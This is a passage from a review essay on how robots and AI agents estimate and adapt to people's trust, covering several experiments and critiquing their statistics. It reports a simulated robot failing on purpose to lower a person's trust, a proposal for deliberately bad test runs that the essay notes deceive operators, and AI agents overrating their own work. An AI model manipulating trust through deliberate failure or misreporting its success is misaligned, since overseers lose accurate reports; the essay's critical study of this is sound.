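The person's response depends on what the robot was doing as well as on trust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a fuller 2018 version of this work, illustrates this with a robot that clears a table of bottles, cans and a wine glass, and tracks trust on a seven-point scale. Suppose 95% of people with high trust and 80% of people with low trust would let it pick up a plastic bottle, but only 85% and 30% would let it pick up the glass. If a person is equally likely to have high or low trust at the start, the chance that they have high trust rises to 54% if they let the robot take the bottle and to 74% if they let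 it take the glass.

This still assumes that the person was watching. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had people track a target while supervising a mobile robot arm as it collected objects. They examined how the robot's actions and performance affected both trust and engagement. A person's performance on a second task might help a robot interpret silence, since someone tracking a target perfectly is probably not watching the arm closely.

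### Trust over repeated meetings

A robot may also meet the same person many times. Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, divide trust into a person's general tendency to trust, their trust in this robot before they start, and what they learn from working with it. Two questionnaires measure the first two layers, and their average gives the starting value T(0). After that,

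T(t + 1) = T(t) + 0.25 × (E(t) − T(t)),

where E(t) is the quality of the latest experience. Trust moves a quarter of the way towards each new experience. Unlike the Beta and OPTIMo models, this one produces a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

The researchers tested it with 45 people who played a bluffing card game with advice from NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden experimenter. Participants played four sessions in one day and rated their trust after each. E(t) combines the quality of the robot's advice, whether the participant rejected it, how risky the moment was, and the mismatch between expected and actual failures.

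This calculation can raise the trust estimate even when the participant has learned never to listen to the robot. The model scores performance as good if the advice was right, or if it was wrong but the participant rejected it. If a robot gives only bad advice at risky moments and the participant rejects all of it, then performance, rejection and risk all equal 1, expected failures match actual ones, and E(t) reaches its maximum. A starting trust of 0.60 would rise to 0.87 after four such sessions.

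Alzahrani and colleagues report strong agreement between the modelled scores and the ratings, with a correlation of 0.85. The ratings and the session number together explained 75% of the variation in the modelled score. But in a second analysis, the modelled score explained only 6.3% of the variation in the ratings. With a single predictor, the percentage explained is the square of the correlation, whichever variable is the predictor, so a correlation of 0.85 should have given about 72%.

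The two results cannot both describe the same scores, and the weaker one is more plausible. The first analysis implies that the modelled score rises by 0.90 for each point of rated trust, but the modelled scores varied too little for that. They were also, on average, 0.16 to 0.18 below the ratings in every session. Even the weak agreement may be partly due to the starting value, because one of the two questionnaires used to set it has the same scale as the later ratings.

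Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025), in *The Architecture of Trust*, used the same equations in a memory game in which the robot's advice was wrong 20% of the time. They replaced the high or low risk setting with a value that rises as the player runs out of turns. Ratings and session number again significantly predicted the modelled score, but a robot would need to predict the person's trust from the modelled score.

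### Signals from the body

Physiological sensors could provide evidence of trust without asking the operator to do anything. In studies that Guo and Yang summarise, Hu and colleagues used brain activity and the skin's electrical response to classify people as trusting or distrusting. Lu and Sarter used eye-tracking measures, including how long people looked at one point and how far their gaze travelled. Lu later tested three machine-learning methods for classifying trust from such measures.

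Eye tracking seems the most useful of these for an inverse trust estimate, because it can show whether the operator was watching. A robot could then ignore a lack of interruptions while the operator was looking elsewhere.

Brain and skin signals are harder to interpret. An operator's skin may respond to a threat in the street as well as to the robot's driving, so the robot would have to work out what caused the response. Guo and Yang also point out that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise, which is one reason they built a model that does not use them. The participants in the card game wore glasses and a wristband that recorded data, but the three-layered model does not use those data.

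### How often do robots act on these estimates?

For their systematic review, *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) searched three databases for work published from 2013 to 2023. They found 1,916 papers, of which 101 met their criteria. To qualify, a paper had to propose a mathematical model of trust for a robot or similar agent and test it in an experiment. Some of the models cover how far a robot should trust others, and some cover how far others trust the robot. The reviewers call the second kind of trust "natural trust", which corresponds to inverse trust.

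Robots seldom use models of people's trust to change what they do, according to Vinanzi and colleagues, who cite a 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues. They add that researchers have recently begun to build trust into robots' behaviour. Their search ended in December 2023, too early to include Dagdanov's work or the three-layered model, but neither of those used its estimate of trust to change the robot's behaviour.

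The reviewers also argue that models should go beyond performance and include how trust is repaired and how people and robots respond to each other.

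## Does adapting to estimated trust work with real people?

Several research groups have built robots that act on an estimate of trust and tested them with people. These robots usually did better than robots that ignored trust. The trust estimate was not always the reason, though, because in some experiments a simple fixed rule might have done nearly as well.

### Planning with trust as a hidden state

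Chen and colleagues' POMDP lets a robot both estimate trust and choose its actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* applies it to a table with three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the robot reaches for one object, and the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves.

The state is everything that matters for the next step. Here it consists of the objects left on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it cannot. The robot's possible actions are the objects it can reach for, and its observations are whether the person intervenes. The reward gives the team points for each outcome:

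| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot clears the object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person picks it up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot also needs a model of how trust changes and how trust affects what people do. Chen and colleagues learned this model from data on 222 online participants, who watched videos of the robot, decided whether to intervene, and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and people with high trust lost more when the robot failed.

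In the resulting model, the chance that a person lets the robot continue is

S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure).

Here b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which grows with trust, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If b rises from 50% to 90%, the probability that the person lets the robot take a bottle rises from 62% to 71%, while the probability for the glass rises from 5% to 86%, so trust matters far more for the glass.

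The model's figure for a bottle cannot exceed 73%, which seems low for an object that does no harm when dropped. The model also fitted the data only slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had at least three more adjustable parameters.

A simplified example shows why the robot might give up points at first. In this version there is no can, and the robot never fails. The person is equally likely to start with low trust (b = 0.5) or high trust (b = 0.9), and each success they watch has a 40% chance of raising low trust to high.

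| | First step | Glass | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass first, then three bottles | 1.4 points | 1.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Three bottles, then the glass | 0.7 points | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |

Starting with a bottle halves the expected reward for the first step. But by the time the robot reaches for the glass, the chance that the person has high trust has risen from 50% to 79%, and the extra points for the glass exceed the loss.

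A robot might also reach for the can partly to find out how far the person trusts it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. Their planner then reversed the order and had the robot reach for the glass first, when people were most likely to step in. When the researchers also let the simulated robot fail on purpose, it sometimes dropped bottles to lower a person's trust before it tried the glass.

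*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the same structure to another task, in which a robot encounters incidents as it moves through a workspace. The person's decisions to take over serve as evidence of trust.

### Clearing the table with people

Chen and colleagues compared their planner with a "myopic" robot, which ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. In the online experiment, 101 people worked with the trust-based robot and 100 with the myopic one, again through videos. Another 20 people worked with a real robot arm, ten in each condition. Participants rated their trust, but the robot had no access to the ratings.

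Teams with the trust-based robot scored significantly more points in both experiments. Based on the published statistics, the advantage was about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in person, although ten people per group is too few for a precise figure. The gain came from fewer interventions. Online, people stopped the trust-based robot 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In person, nobody stopped it for the can, and people stopped it 71% less often for the glass.

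However, average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots. Both cleared every object they were allowed to take, so both gave people reason to trust them. Chen and colleagues also found that a success raised trust more when it came early. People who let the myopic robot take the glass at the start saw an impressive success, which may have made up for the more frequent interventions.

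The experiments provide good evidence that the order of the objects matters, but much weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate anyone's trust. The planner put the bottles first and the glass last, and an engineer could have programmed that order for everybody. A third robot that always used this order would have shown whether the running estimate added anything. The robot also never failed in these tests, so every intervention was a mistake and more reliance was always better.

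### Asking for help

A robot that expects an interruption can ask for help instead. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) tested this with a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves, some easy to reach and others with obstacles in the way. For each object, the robot either tried by itself or asked the supervisor to steer its arm with a joystick. The supervisor could stop an attempt and take over.

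The team gained 3 points for a successful attempt and 1 point when the robot asked for help. It gained nothing when the supervisor interrupted, and lost 4 points when the robot failed. The robot succeeded in 97% of its attempts at easy objects and 75% of those at hard ones.

The researchers used one experiment to fit their model and another to test it. In the first, 33 students each supervised a robot through 71 attempts or requests for help. The fitted model has only two levels of trust, high and low. For easy objects, the level made almost no difference, since even people with low trust let the robot try 97% of the time. For hard objects, people let it try 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low.

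The researchers used this model to calculate a policy for the robot. It always tries easy objects by itself. It tries hard ones only if it estimates that the chance of high trust is above about 73%, and otherwise asks for help.

In the second experiment, 18 new participants worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust, in random order. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. The trust-aware robot also collected more objects by itself and had fewer interruptions. On a trust survey, participants averaged 50.7 after working with the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after working with the other, a significant difference. The average before the experiment was 44, and the rise to 50.7 was not quite significant.

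Mangalindan and colleagues describe the robot's requests as a way to build trust when trust is low. But immediate rewards alone explain the policy. If the robot tries a hard object and the supervisor allows it, the expected reward is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points. If b is the chance that trust is high, the expected reward for trying is

1.25 × [0.94b + 0.43(1 − b)].

This exceeds the 1 point for asking when b is above 0.73, which is also the full planner's threshold. Planning for future trust made almost no difference. The robot asked for help mainly because a distrustful supervisor would probably have stopped it anyway.

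The comparison robot, which ignored trust, never asked for help, but the decision was close. In the first experiment, people interrupted 18% of the attempts at hard objects, so the robot could expect 1.02 points for trying and 1 for asking. If the interruption rate had been just over 20%, it would have asked for help with every hard object. By the model's figures, it would then have scored about 56 points for the 20 easy objects and 20 for the 20 hard ones. That total of 76 would have given it roughly half of the trust-aware robot's advantage without estimating trust.

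The result also depends on how many points the team gets when the robot asks for help. Each request makes the supervisor do work the robot was supposed to take over, and the researchers chose to give the team one point for it. If they had chosen half a point, immediate rewards would never have favoured asking.

### Learning what the person wants

The hurried and cautious operators in Floyd and colleagues' city example value different things. University of Michigan researchers and their co-authors tested a robot that learns what its user values. In their game, a soldier searches 40 sites in a town for gunmen. At each site, a software agent advises the participant whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it takes about 15 seconds, but entering without it reduces the soldier's health if a gunman is there.

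The agent assumes that a person follows its advice with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise tends to choose whatever suits their own balance between time and health. It works backwards from the person's choices to estimate that balance, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It estimates trust with Guo and Yang's Beta model, and counts its advice as a success if the advice turned out better by the person's own standards.

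The researchers compared three strategies. A "non-learner" assumed the person shared its values. A "non-adaptive learner" estimated the person's values and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still gave advice based on its own. An "adaptive learner" adopted the person's values. Each participant played one mission with each strategy.

*Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) was a small first report, in which 12 engineering students trusted the adaptive learner most and agreed with it most often. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) then reported two larger experiments. In one, 30 people worked with agents that started with a good estimate of what most people want, based on earlier players. In the other, 24 people worked with agents that had no such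 information. The table compares the non-learner, whose values were fixed, with the adaptive learner.

| Average result | Good starting estimate: fixed | Good starting estimate: adaptive | No starting estimate: fixed | No starting estimate: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Agreement with advice (out of 40) | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
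| Intention to rely on the agent (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Team performance (higher is better) | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

Without a starting estimate, adaptation significantly raised trust, agreement and the intention to rely on the agent, and reduced frustration. With a good starting estimate, it made no significant difference to trust or agreement, and people were less willing to rely on the adaptive agent than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive agent's small adjustments may have made it less predictable.

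Neither experiment found a significant effect on team performance, a score based on the health and time left, weighted by each participant's stated preferences. Scores varied so much between people that an experiment of this size could easily have missed a difference of 5 or 6 points.

The fixed agent with good starting values had the highest average trust and performance in the table. The two experiments used different people, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a designer should first find out what users generally want. Adaptation looked so useful in the second experiment partly because the fixed agent there gave time and health equal weight, while most people cared more about health. The participants were all students at one university, and a single setting that suits most people would be harder to find for a more varied group.

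Agreement is also a poor measure of reliance here. Suppose a person's trust is 0.6, and they would choose the recommended action on their own 20% of the time. In the agent's model, they will agree with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the agent learns their values and recommends something they would choose 80% of the time, the probability rises to 0.92. The person relies on the agent no more than before, because the increase comes from recommending what they would probably have chosen anyway.

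### Using trust to work more efficiently

A robot may know a more efficient way to do a task than its supervisor expects, but if it uses that plan, the supervisor may stop it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a robot that follows the expected plan while the supervisor's trust is low and switches to its own plan when trust is high.

In a test of this approach, 79 people, mostly students, supervised a robot for ten rounds as it moved around a building or fetched coffee. Participants had a different map from the robot's, so its shortest route could look wrong to them. In each round they chose between watching the robot and labelling images for extra points. If the robot failed while they were labelling, they lost 200 points.

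Participants answered four questions about trust after each round. The robot used their answers to choose its plan, following the expected plan at the two lower levels of trust and the efficient plan at the two higher ones. The experiment therefore tested whether a robot can make good use of the trust people report, but didn't test whether it can infer trust from their behaviour.

By the last round, average trust was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took the efficient route. Both differences were significant. Trust grew fastest with a robot that always did what people expected, but its total cost averaged 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot.

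The size of that saving depends heavily on the planning costs the researchers assigned to the robot's routes. They added those costs to the minutes people spent watching the robot. At about three minutes a round, watching could add no more than 30 to the total, so nearly all of the saving came from the planning costs. The researchers assigned up to 245 units to moving through or clearing rubble, and 1 to most other actions.

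The published test statistic for the saving, t = 9.63, also does not fit the published averages and standard deviations. With at most 18 people in the group that always saw the expected plan, those figures give a t of at most about 3. That would still be significant, but it is much weaker evidence.

### Trust, reliance and performance

These experiments measured three different effects, and an improvement in one did not guarantee an improvement in the others.

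| Experiment | Trust ratings | Reliance | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table clearing, compared with a robot that ignored trust | No significant difference | Fewer interventions | Higher |
| Asking for help, compared with never asking | Higher | Fewer interruptions | Higher |
| Learning values with a good starting estimate, compared with fixed values | No significant difference | Same agreement, lower intention to rely | No significant difference |
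| Learning values without one, compared with fixed values | Higher | More agreement, higher intention to rely | No significant difference |
| Switching plans, compared with always doing what people expect | Slower growth | Counted only as part of the cost | Lower total cost |

Trust ratings alone would not reveal the table-clearing robot's main benefit. They would also make the adaptive adviser look like a clear success, although nobody has shown that it helped the team search the town any better.

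Floyd's method counts fewer interruptions as success by definition. These experiments support the idea that a robot can reduce interruptions by adapting, but the robots that did so had much more information than Floyd's. The table-clearing and shelf robots had models fitted to earlier participants on the same task, and knew how often they would succeed.

### Does better behaviour restore trust after a failure?

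Floyd's robot is designed on the assumption that trust will recover once it finds an acceptable behaviour. The timing of its failures makes recovery harder. Desai and colleagues found that early failures led to much lower trust than late ones, according to *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. A robot that starts with a random behaviour and searches for a better one makes most of its mistakes early, when they damage trust most.

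In the model that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted to data from the shelf experiment, a failure with an easy object turned high trust into low 71% of the time, compared with 33% for a hard object. Once trust was low, succeeding with a hard object restored it 64% of the time, while succeeding with an easy one did nothing to restore it.

A distrustful supervisor gives the robot few chances to do that. They let it try a hard object only 43% of the time, and it succeeds in 75% of those attempts, so the chance of regaining their trust through a success is

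0.43 × 0.75 × 0.64 = 0.21

for each hard object, or about once in five. Asking for help with a hard object restored trust 13% of the time, or about once in eight. Requests are therefore slower but avoid the risk of another failure.

These figures are very uncertain because the participants seldom had low trust. The reported uncertainty is 0.27 for the 64% figure and 0.17 for the 13% figure. Since 0.17 is larger than the 13% effect, it is unclear whether asking for help restores trust at all.

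The finding about easy successes appears to conflict with the table-clearing experiment, where picking up bottles raised trust. One possible explanation is that people who have seen the robot fail learn little from an easy success, because they already expected it to manage easy objects. Another is that the shelf model cannot represent a small increase in trust because it has only two levels, whereas the table-clearing model has seven.

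If easy successes do little to repair trust, a robot that counts completed commands will overestimate how much its operator trusts it. Floyd's robot could complete five simple errands after a serious failure and classify its behaviour as trustworthy, while the operator still would not let it do anything difficult. Designers could correct for this by giving difficult tasks more weight.

### When robots stop responding

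People who meet a robot for the first time in an emergency have to rely on "swift trust", a provisional trust based on first impressions and what they know about whoever supplied the robot. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens to this trust when robots become unresponsive.

Researchers recruited 22 people at a public venue in Bristol, including a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant inspected a large room for gas leaks with two small wheeled robots as teammates, both secretly controlled by the experimenters. Participants scanned codes that stood for gas valves. Half of the valves were "damaged", and for each of these the participant had to call a robot over and wait while it scanned a second code.

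For half the participants, communication failed for three minutes. A message warned of a possible communications problem. The robots carried on with their rounds but ignored calls for help. After that, they responded normally until the participant chose to finish.

At the end, trust was significantly lower among people who had experienced the failure than among those who had not. Their ratings of the robots' integrity and of how far the robots acted as part of the team had also changed for the worse relative to the other group's. This is surprising because a lost connection has no bearing on a robot's integrity, and the participants had been warned about it. The gap remained after a period of normal service, but participants were surveyed only before and after the task, so it is unclear whether trust had begun to recover.

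Webb and Hunt (2026) report in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that people found it especially frustrating when an unresponsive robot was close by. One participant said after the experiment, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in trust were also correlated with how closely a participant's movements were synchronised with those of the robot they used most, so synchronisation might be a way to detect lost trust without asking people about it.

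A robot that counts interruptions would have missed this loss of trust. With the connection down, it would have received no commands to complete and no orders to stop, so its score would not have changed. It would have needed to treat the broken connection as evidence that trust had probably fallen.

This experiment shows that newly formed teams can lose trust quickly, though only about 11 people experienced the failure. Because the robots did not adapt, it does not show whether an adaptive robot could regain that trust.

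### Apologies, explanations and promises

A robot can also try to repair trust by what it says. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert reviewed experiments on this in 2022. Webb and Hunt summarise the findings as mixed, with no strategy clearly better than the rest. Apologies tend to work better soon after the failure. Explanations and denials have had varying success, and explanations work less well after serious failures. Researchers have often tested promises together with apologies or explanations, and the results for promises alone are inconsistent.

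The finding on apologies suggests that a robot may apologise too late for its first mistake if it waits for several interruptions before concluding that something is wrong. It would do better to apologise as soon as it detects a collision or a missed deadline, without waiting for its trust score to fall.

An explanation also depends on a correct diagnosis. Floyd and Aha's robot could explain that it had changed because it was too slow, but if the operator had stopped it over a near miss with a pedestrian, the explanation would probably make matters worse. Promises carry a similar risk while a robot is still searching for behaviour the operator will accept. It can promise to drive differently, but the operator may reject the next behaviour too.

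### Aiming for sufficient trust

A robot may not need to repair trust fully. Webb and Hunt propose that robots aim for trust that is good enough for the task, which they call "satisficing" trust. The amount needed changes during a mission. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it map an empty building, but not enough to let it choose between continuing a search and helping an injured person.

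When people trust the robot less than the task requires, the team can raise their trust, for example through explanations or better performance. It can also give a human more control, so that the task requires less trust. If people trust the robot more than its abilities justify, the robot can warn them about its limits.

Webb and Hunt's plan for doing this starts before the mission. Team members would fill in a trust survey, learn how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, and agree when control should pass between robot and human. During the mission, each robot would keep one model of its trust in its teammates and another of their trust in it (an inverse trust estimate). The robots would use evidence such as manual overrides, closer monitoring and keeping a distance, rather than survey questions, which Webb and Hunt think would be unwelcome in a high-risk mission. Afterwards,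 the team would use the recorded data to check whether different actions would have worked better.

This is a proposed framework and has not been tested as a whole, but the shelf robot already does part of it. It tries easy objects at almost any level of estimated trust, because even distrustful supervisors nearly always let it. It tries hard ones only when it estimates at least a 73% chance that trust is high, and otherwise hands control to the supervisor. The team can therefore keep working while trust is low.

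The required level is hard to set. The shelf robot's threshold follows from known success rates and a scoring system that the researchers invented. A rescue team would have to decide how many minutes of a firefighter's time are worth a given risk of robot failure, and the answer could change when the fire spreads. Webb and Hunt acknowledge that an improvised team may also have no time for the survey or the training. They suggest that fire services and similar organisations could standardise their rules for handing over control, so that people know what to expect from an unfamiliar robot.

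### From the laboratory to the field

Only the table-clearing and gas-leak experiments used physical robots, and experimenters steered the robots in the gas-leak study. In the other experiments, participants supervised agents on a screen or took advice from them. The town-search adviser was purely software, so the results with it may carry over to other software that gives advice, at least where people can see soon afterwards whether the advice was good. Users would have much less evidence for judging a software agent that takes hours over a task or whose mistakes show up weeks later.

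The stakes were also low, since participants only lost points when a robot failed. They knew from the scoring how much each failure mattered, whereas real operators have to judge that for themselves and may disagree with the designer. Someone whose own safety depends on the robot might intervene much sooner than the fitted models predict.

Briefings may have affected the results too. Before the shelf experiment, participants were told that the robot could recognise difficult objects and adjust to them, and in the fitted model a person had an 82% chance of starting with high trust. Webb and Hunt cite a 2023 study in which what people heard about an AI chatbot beforehand changed how trustworthy and effective they found it. An operator who has heard bad reports about a robot may start with much lower trust, and the shelf model is based on little data from people who start that way.

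The experiments were also short. Participants in the shelf study spent about an hour with the robot, and the supervisors in Zahedi and Sreedharan's study saw ten rounds. Over months, people might get used to a robot's requests for help or grow tired of them, and its abilities could change as engineers update it.

Finally, three research groups removed inattentive people from their data. Chen and colleagues dropped online participants who failed an attention check. Mangalindan and colleagues left out 8 of their 59 participants, for reasons such as constantly checking their phones or failing to follow basic instructions. Zahedi and Sreedharan excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of its behaviour. These are reasonable ways to get clean data about trust, but a robot in the field would also have to work with operators who look away,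 and an inverse trust estimate is most likely to be wrong when such operators stay silent.

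## Should the agent seek more trust, or trust that matches its ability?

Floyd, Drinkwater and Aha's robot adapts only to raise its operator's trust. This helps when the operator trusts it too little, as the 2014 papers assume. If the operator trusts it too much, the robot should try to lower that trust. Trust calibration covers both cases because it means raising or lowering trust to match the robot's actual ability.

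### The case for more trust

The strongest reason to seek more trust is that distrust can put people in danger. If a robot can search an unstable building but its operator won't send it, somebody has to go in instead. That person might be killed, which is worse than losing a robot because the operator trusted it too much.

Distrust can also persist because it keeps people from seeing evidence against it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) points out that people revise their trust when they get new evidence, but may get none until they change what they do. An operator who never uses the robot for a task won't find out that it could have done it. The robot therefore has a reason to act instead of waiting for the operator to trust it more.

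Low trust can also lead people to reject good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) studied medical doctors who made a diagnosis and could then change it after seeing an AI assistant's suggestion. When the AI was right and the doctor had first chosen something else, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest.

All of these arguments assume that the agent is good at the task, so they support raising trust only as far as the agent's ability warrants.

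### When more trust makes a team worse

Suppose a robot succeeds at 70% of tasks and its operator, working alone, at 85%. If the operator delegates a share d of the tasks, chosen without regard to difficulty, the team's success rate is

0.70d + 0.85(1 − d) = 0.85 − 0.15d.

The team succeeds at 82% of all tasks when the operator delegates 20% of them to the robot, and at 71.5% when the operator delegates 90%. Over 200 tasks, the more trusting operator's team fails 21 more times with the same robot. Floyd's robot would count the extra delegation as progress as long as nobody interrupted its work.

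Danger changes this calculation. Let V be the value of a completed task and C the expected harm from sending a person instead of the robot. The robot is the better choice if 0.70V > 0.85V − C, or equivalently if C > 0.15V. The operator should therefore send this robot into a building full of gas, but do a safe job themselves if they have time.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. The robot's 70% might be the average of 95% on the easier half of the tasks and 45% on the harder half, while the operator achieves 85% on both.

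| What the operator delegates | Team success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% |
| Half the tasks, chosen at random | 77.5% |
| Only the easier half | 90% |
| Everything | 70% |

An operator who knows only that the robot succeeds 70% of the time would do every task alone and succeed 85% of the time. To reach 90%, the operator has to know which tasks the robot is good at. To help with this, the robot has to distinguish its easy tasks from its hard ones, as well as estimate its average success rate.

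### Overtrust looks like satisfaction

People sometimes rely on a robot they have just seen fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested this in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). Each participant first followed a robot in an ordinary guidance task. The researchers then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants chose to follow the robot's directions, although half had watched it guide people badly minutes before.

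Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that he had expected some people to trust the robot, but not all of them. The sample was small, however. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had seen fail, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 participants who saw it fail would follow it. The experiment also measured reliance, which can occur without trust. Someone standing in smoke may follow a guide they doubt because they can't think of anything better to do.

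Floyd's trust score cannot detect this kind of overtrust, because it counts an unwatched run as satisfactory. As an operator trusts the robot more and watches it less, the score can keep rising no matter how badly the robot drives. Floyd and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate does not account for overtrust.

### Testing the operator with bad behaviour

As a remedy, Floyd and colleagues suggest an occasional deliberately bad run, with a warning to any operator who doesn't stop it. They don't report testing this.

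A single test could be quite informative. Suppose an attentive operator stops 95% of bad runs, the rate in the group's scripts, while an inattentive one watches only two runs in five and so stops 38%. If the operator is equally likely to be either kind, and lets a bad run finish, the chance that they are inattentive rises from 50% to

0.62 / (0.62 + 0.05) = 93%.

The robot may not have to invent a bad behaviour either, since it keeps a list of those that this operator has rejected.

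The main objection is that the test is most dangerous for the teams it is meant to protect. Their operators are inattentive, so they can't stop a reckless run before the robot hits something, as an attentive operator could.

The test also measures attention, but an operator may reasonably look away from a robot that almost never fails. Whether the operator trusts the robot too much depends on how well it normally performs, which the test doesn't measure.

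The proposed test could also mislead attentive operators. The robot explains the test only if the operator misses it, so an operator who catches it would go on believing that the robot had driven badly by mistake, and would trust it less than it deserves. The robot should therefore reveal every test straight afterwards, and leave any interruption the test causes out of its trust score.

A robot that fails on purpose also deceives its operator, who thinks it is doing its best. Most of this objection would disappear if operators agreed beforehand to occasional unannounced tests, much as office staff accept unannounced fire drills because they know that drills happen. But an operator who expects tests might dismiss a real fault as a test.

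In a safer version, the robot would show the operator a planned route with an obvious error and ask for approval before moving. If the operator approved it, the robot would point out the error and use the correct route. This would test whether the operator checks the robot's plans, but not whether they watch it drive.

### Can an agent judge its own ability?

An agent that wants to calibrate trust needs a second estimate, of its own competence. In their formal account, Centeio Jorge and colleagues express this as

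Bₐ(TWₐ(h)) ≡ TWₐ(h),

which means that the agent's belief about its own trustworthiness is correct. The agent can then compare this belief with its estimate of the human's trust. If the human's trust appears higher, the agent should try to lower it.

An agent that overestimates its own ability will tend to produce overtrust when it tries to calibrate trust. Suppose a robot succeeds 70% of the time but believes it succeeds 90% of the time, and its operator correctly estimates 70%. The robot will conclude that the operator trusts it too little and try to raise that trust, even though the operator's estimate was right.

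*Can you do this?* (2020) describes a self-assessment framework that lets robots answer questions about their chances of success before, during and after a mission, using past performance or comparisons with similar tasks. The paper's evidence is a demonstration on a small humanoid robot. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether such reports help people.

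In one study, 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with craters that would end the task. They could drive the robot themselves or let it drive. Before some tasks, the robot simulated the journey 100 times and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Teams failed significantly less often with these reports, although participants also gave up on more tasks. Self-reported trust rose slightly, but not significantly. If the only goal were higher trust, the reports would count as a failure, even though they prevented failed missions.

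The robot in this experiment could simulate its journey using the rules of the world it was about to cross, which few real robots can do. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) studied a system that had to learn when it was likely to be wrong. Participants worked with two image classifiers, both correct 80% of the time, which could request help with an image. One used the probability it gave its chosen label as its confidence. The other used a second neural network, trained to predict whether the label was correct.

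Over 50 images in the first round, participants left an average of 2.4 errors uncorrected with the classifier that was better at assessing itself, compared with 4.8 with the other. They also took over needlessly about 4 times, compared with 9. Team accuracy was 95% instead of 90%, as the difference in uncorrected errors would predict. Participants trusted the better self-assessor 34% more, although it was no more accurate at classifying images. An agent can apparently earn more trust by showing more clearly when people shouldn't rely on it.

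Only 16 people took part in the two rounds, all engineers and scientists at the laboratory that ran the study. Both classifiers adapted to the participant, so the comparison shows the value of better self-assessment but gives little evidence about the value of estimating trust.

The adaptation rule in the first round had a weakness like that of Floyd's score. The classifier at first asked for help whenever its confidence was below 50%. It lowered this threshold by five points each time the participant ignored a request, and raised it by five when they stepped in unasked. Ten ignored requests in a row would bring the threshold to zero and the classifier would stop asking, so a distracted user could lose the warnings they most needed.

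### Self-assessment in AI agents

In the studies so far, AI agents that carry out long tasks have judged their own work poorly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 programming tasks to three models current at the start of 2026. For each task, another agent running the same model reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it worked.

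| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It matters more than average overconfidence, which is easier to correct. For the GPT model, a standard statistical adjustment reduced the typical gap between predicted and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But this kind of adjustment does not make the estimates better at separating good work from bad. With discrimination of 0.58, most of the corrected estimates would be near 35%, which is accurate on average but gives a user little help in deciding what to check.

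Kaddour and colleagues got better results by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The share of failed tasks that received an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT, the instruction lowered estimates by a similar amount for failures and successes. For the other two models, it lowered them more for failures, though the differences were not statistically significant.

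Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a task. The models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational given their estimates of success, so the poor decisions came from those estimates.

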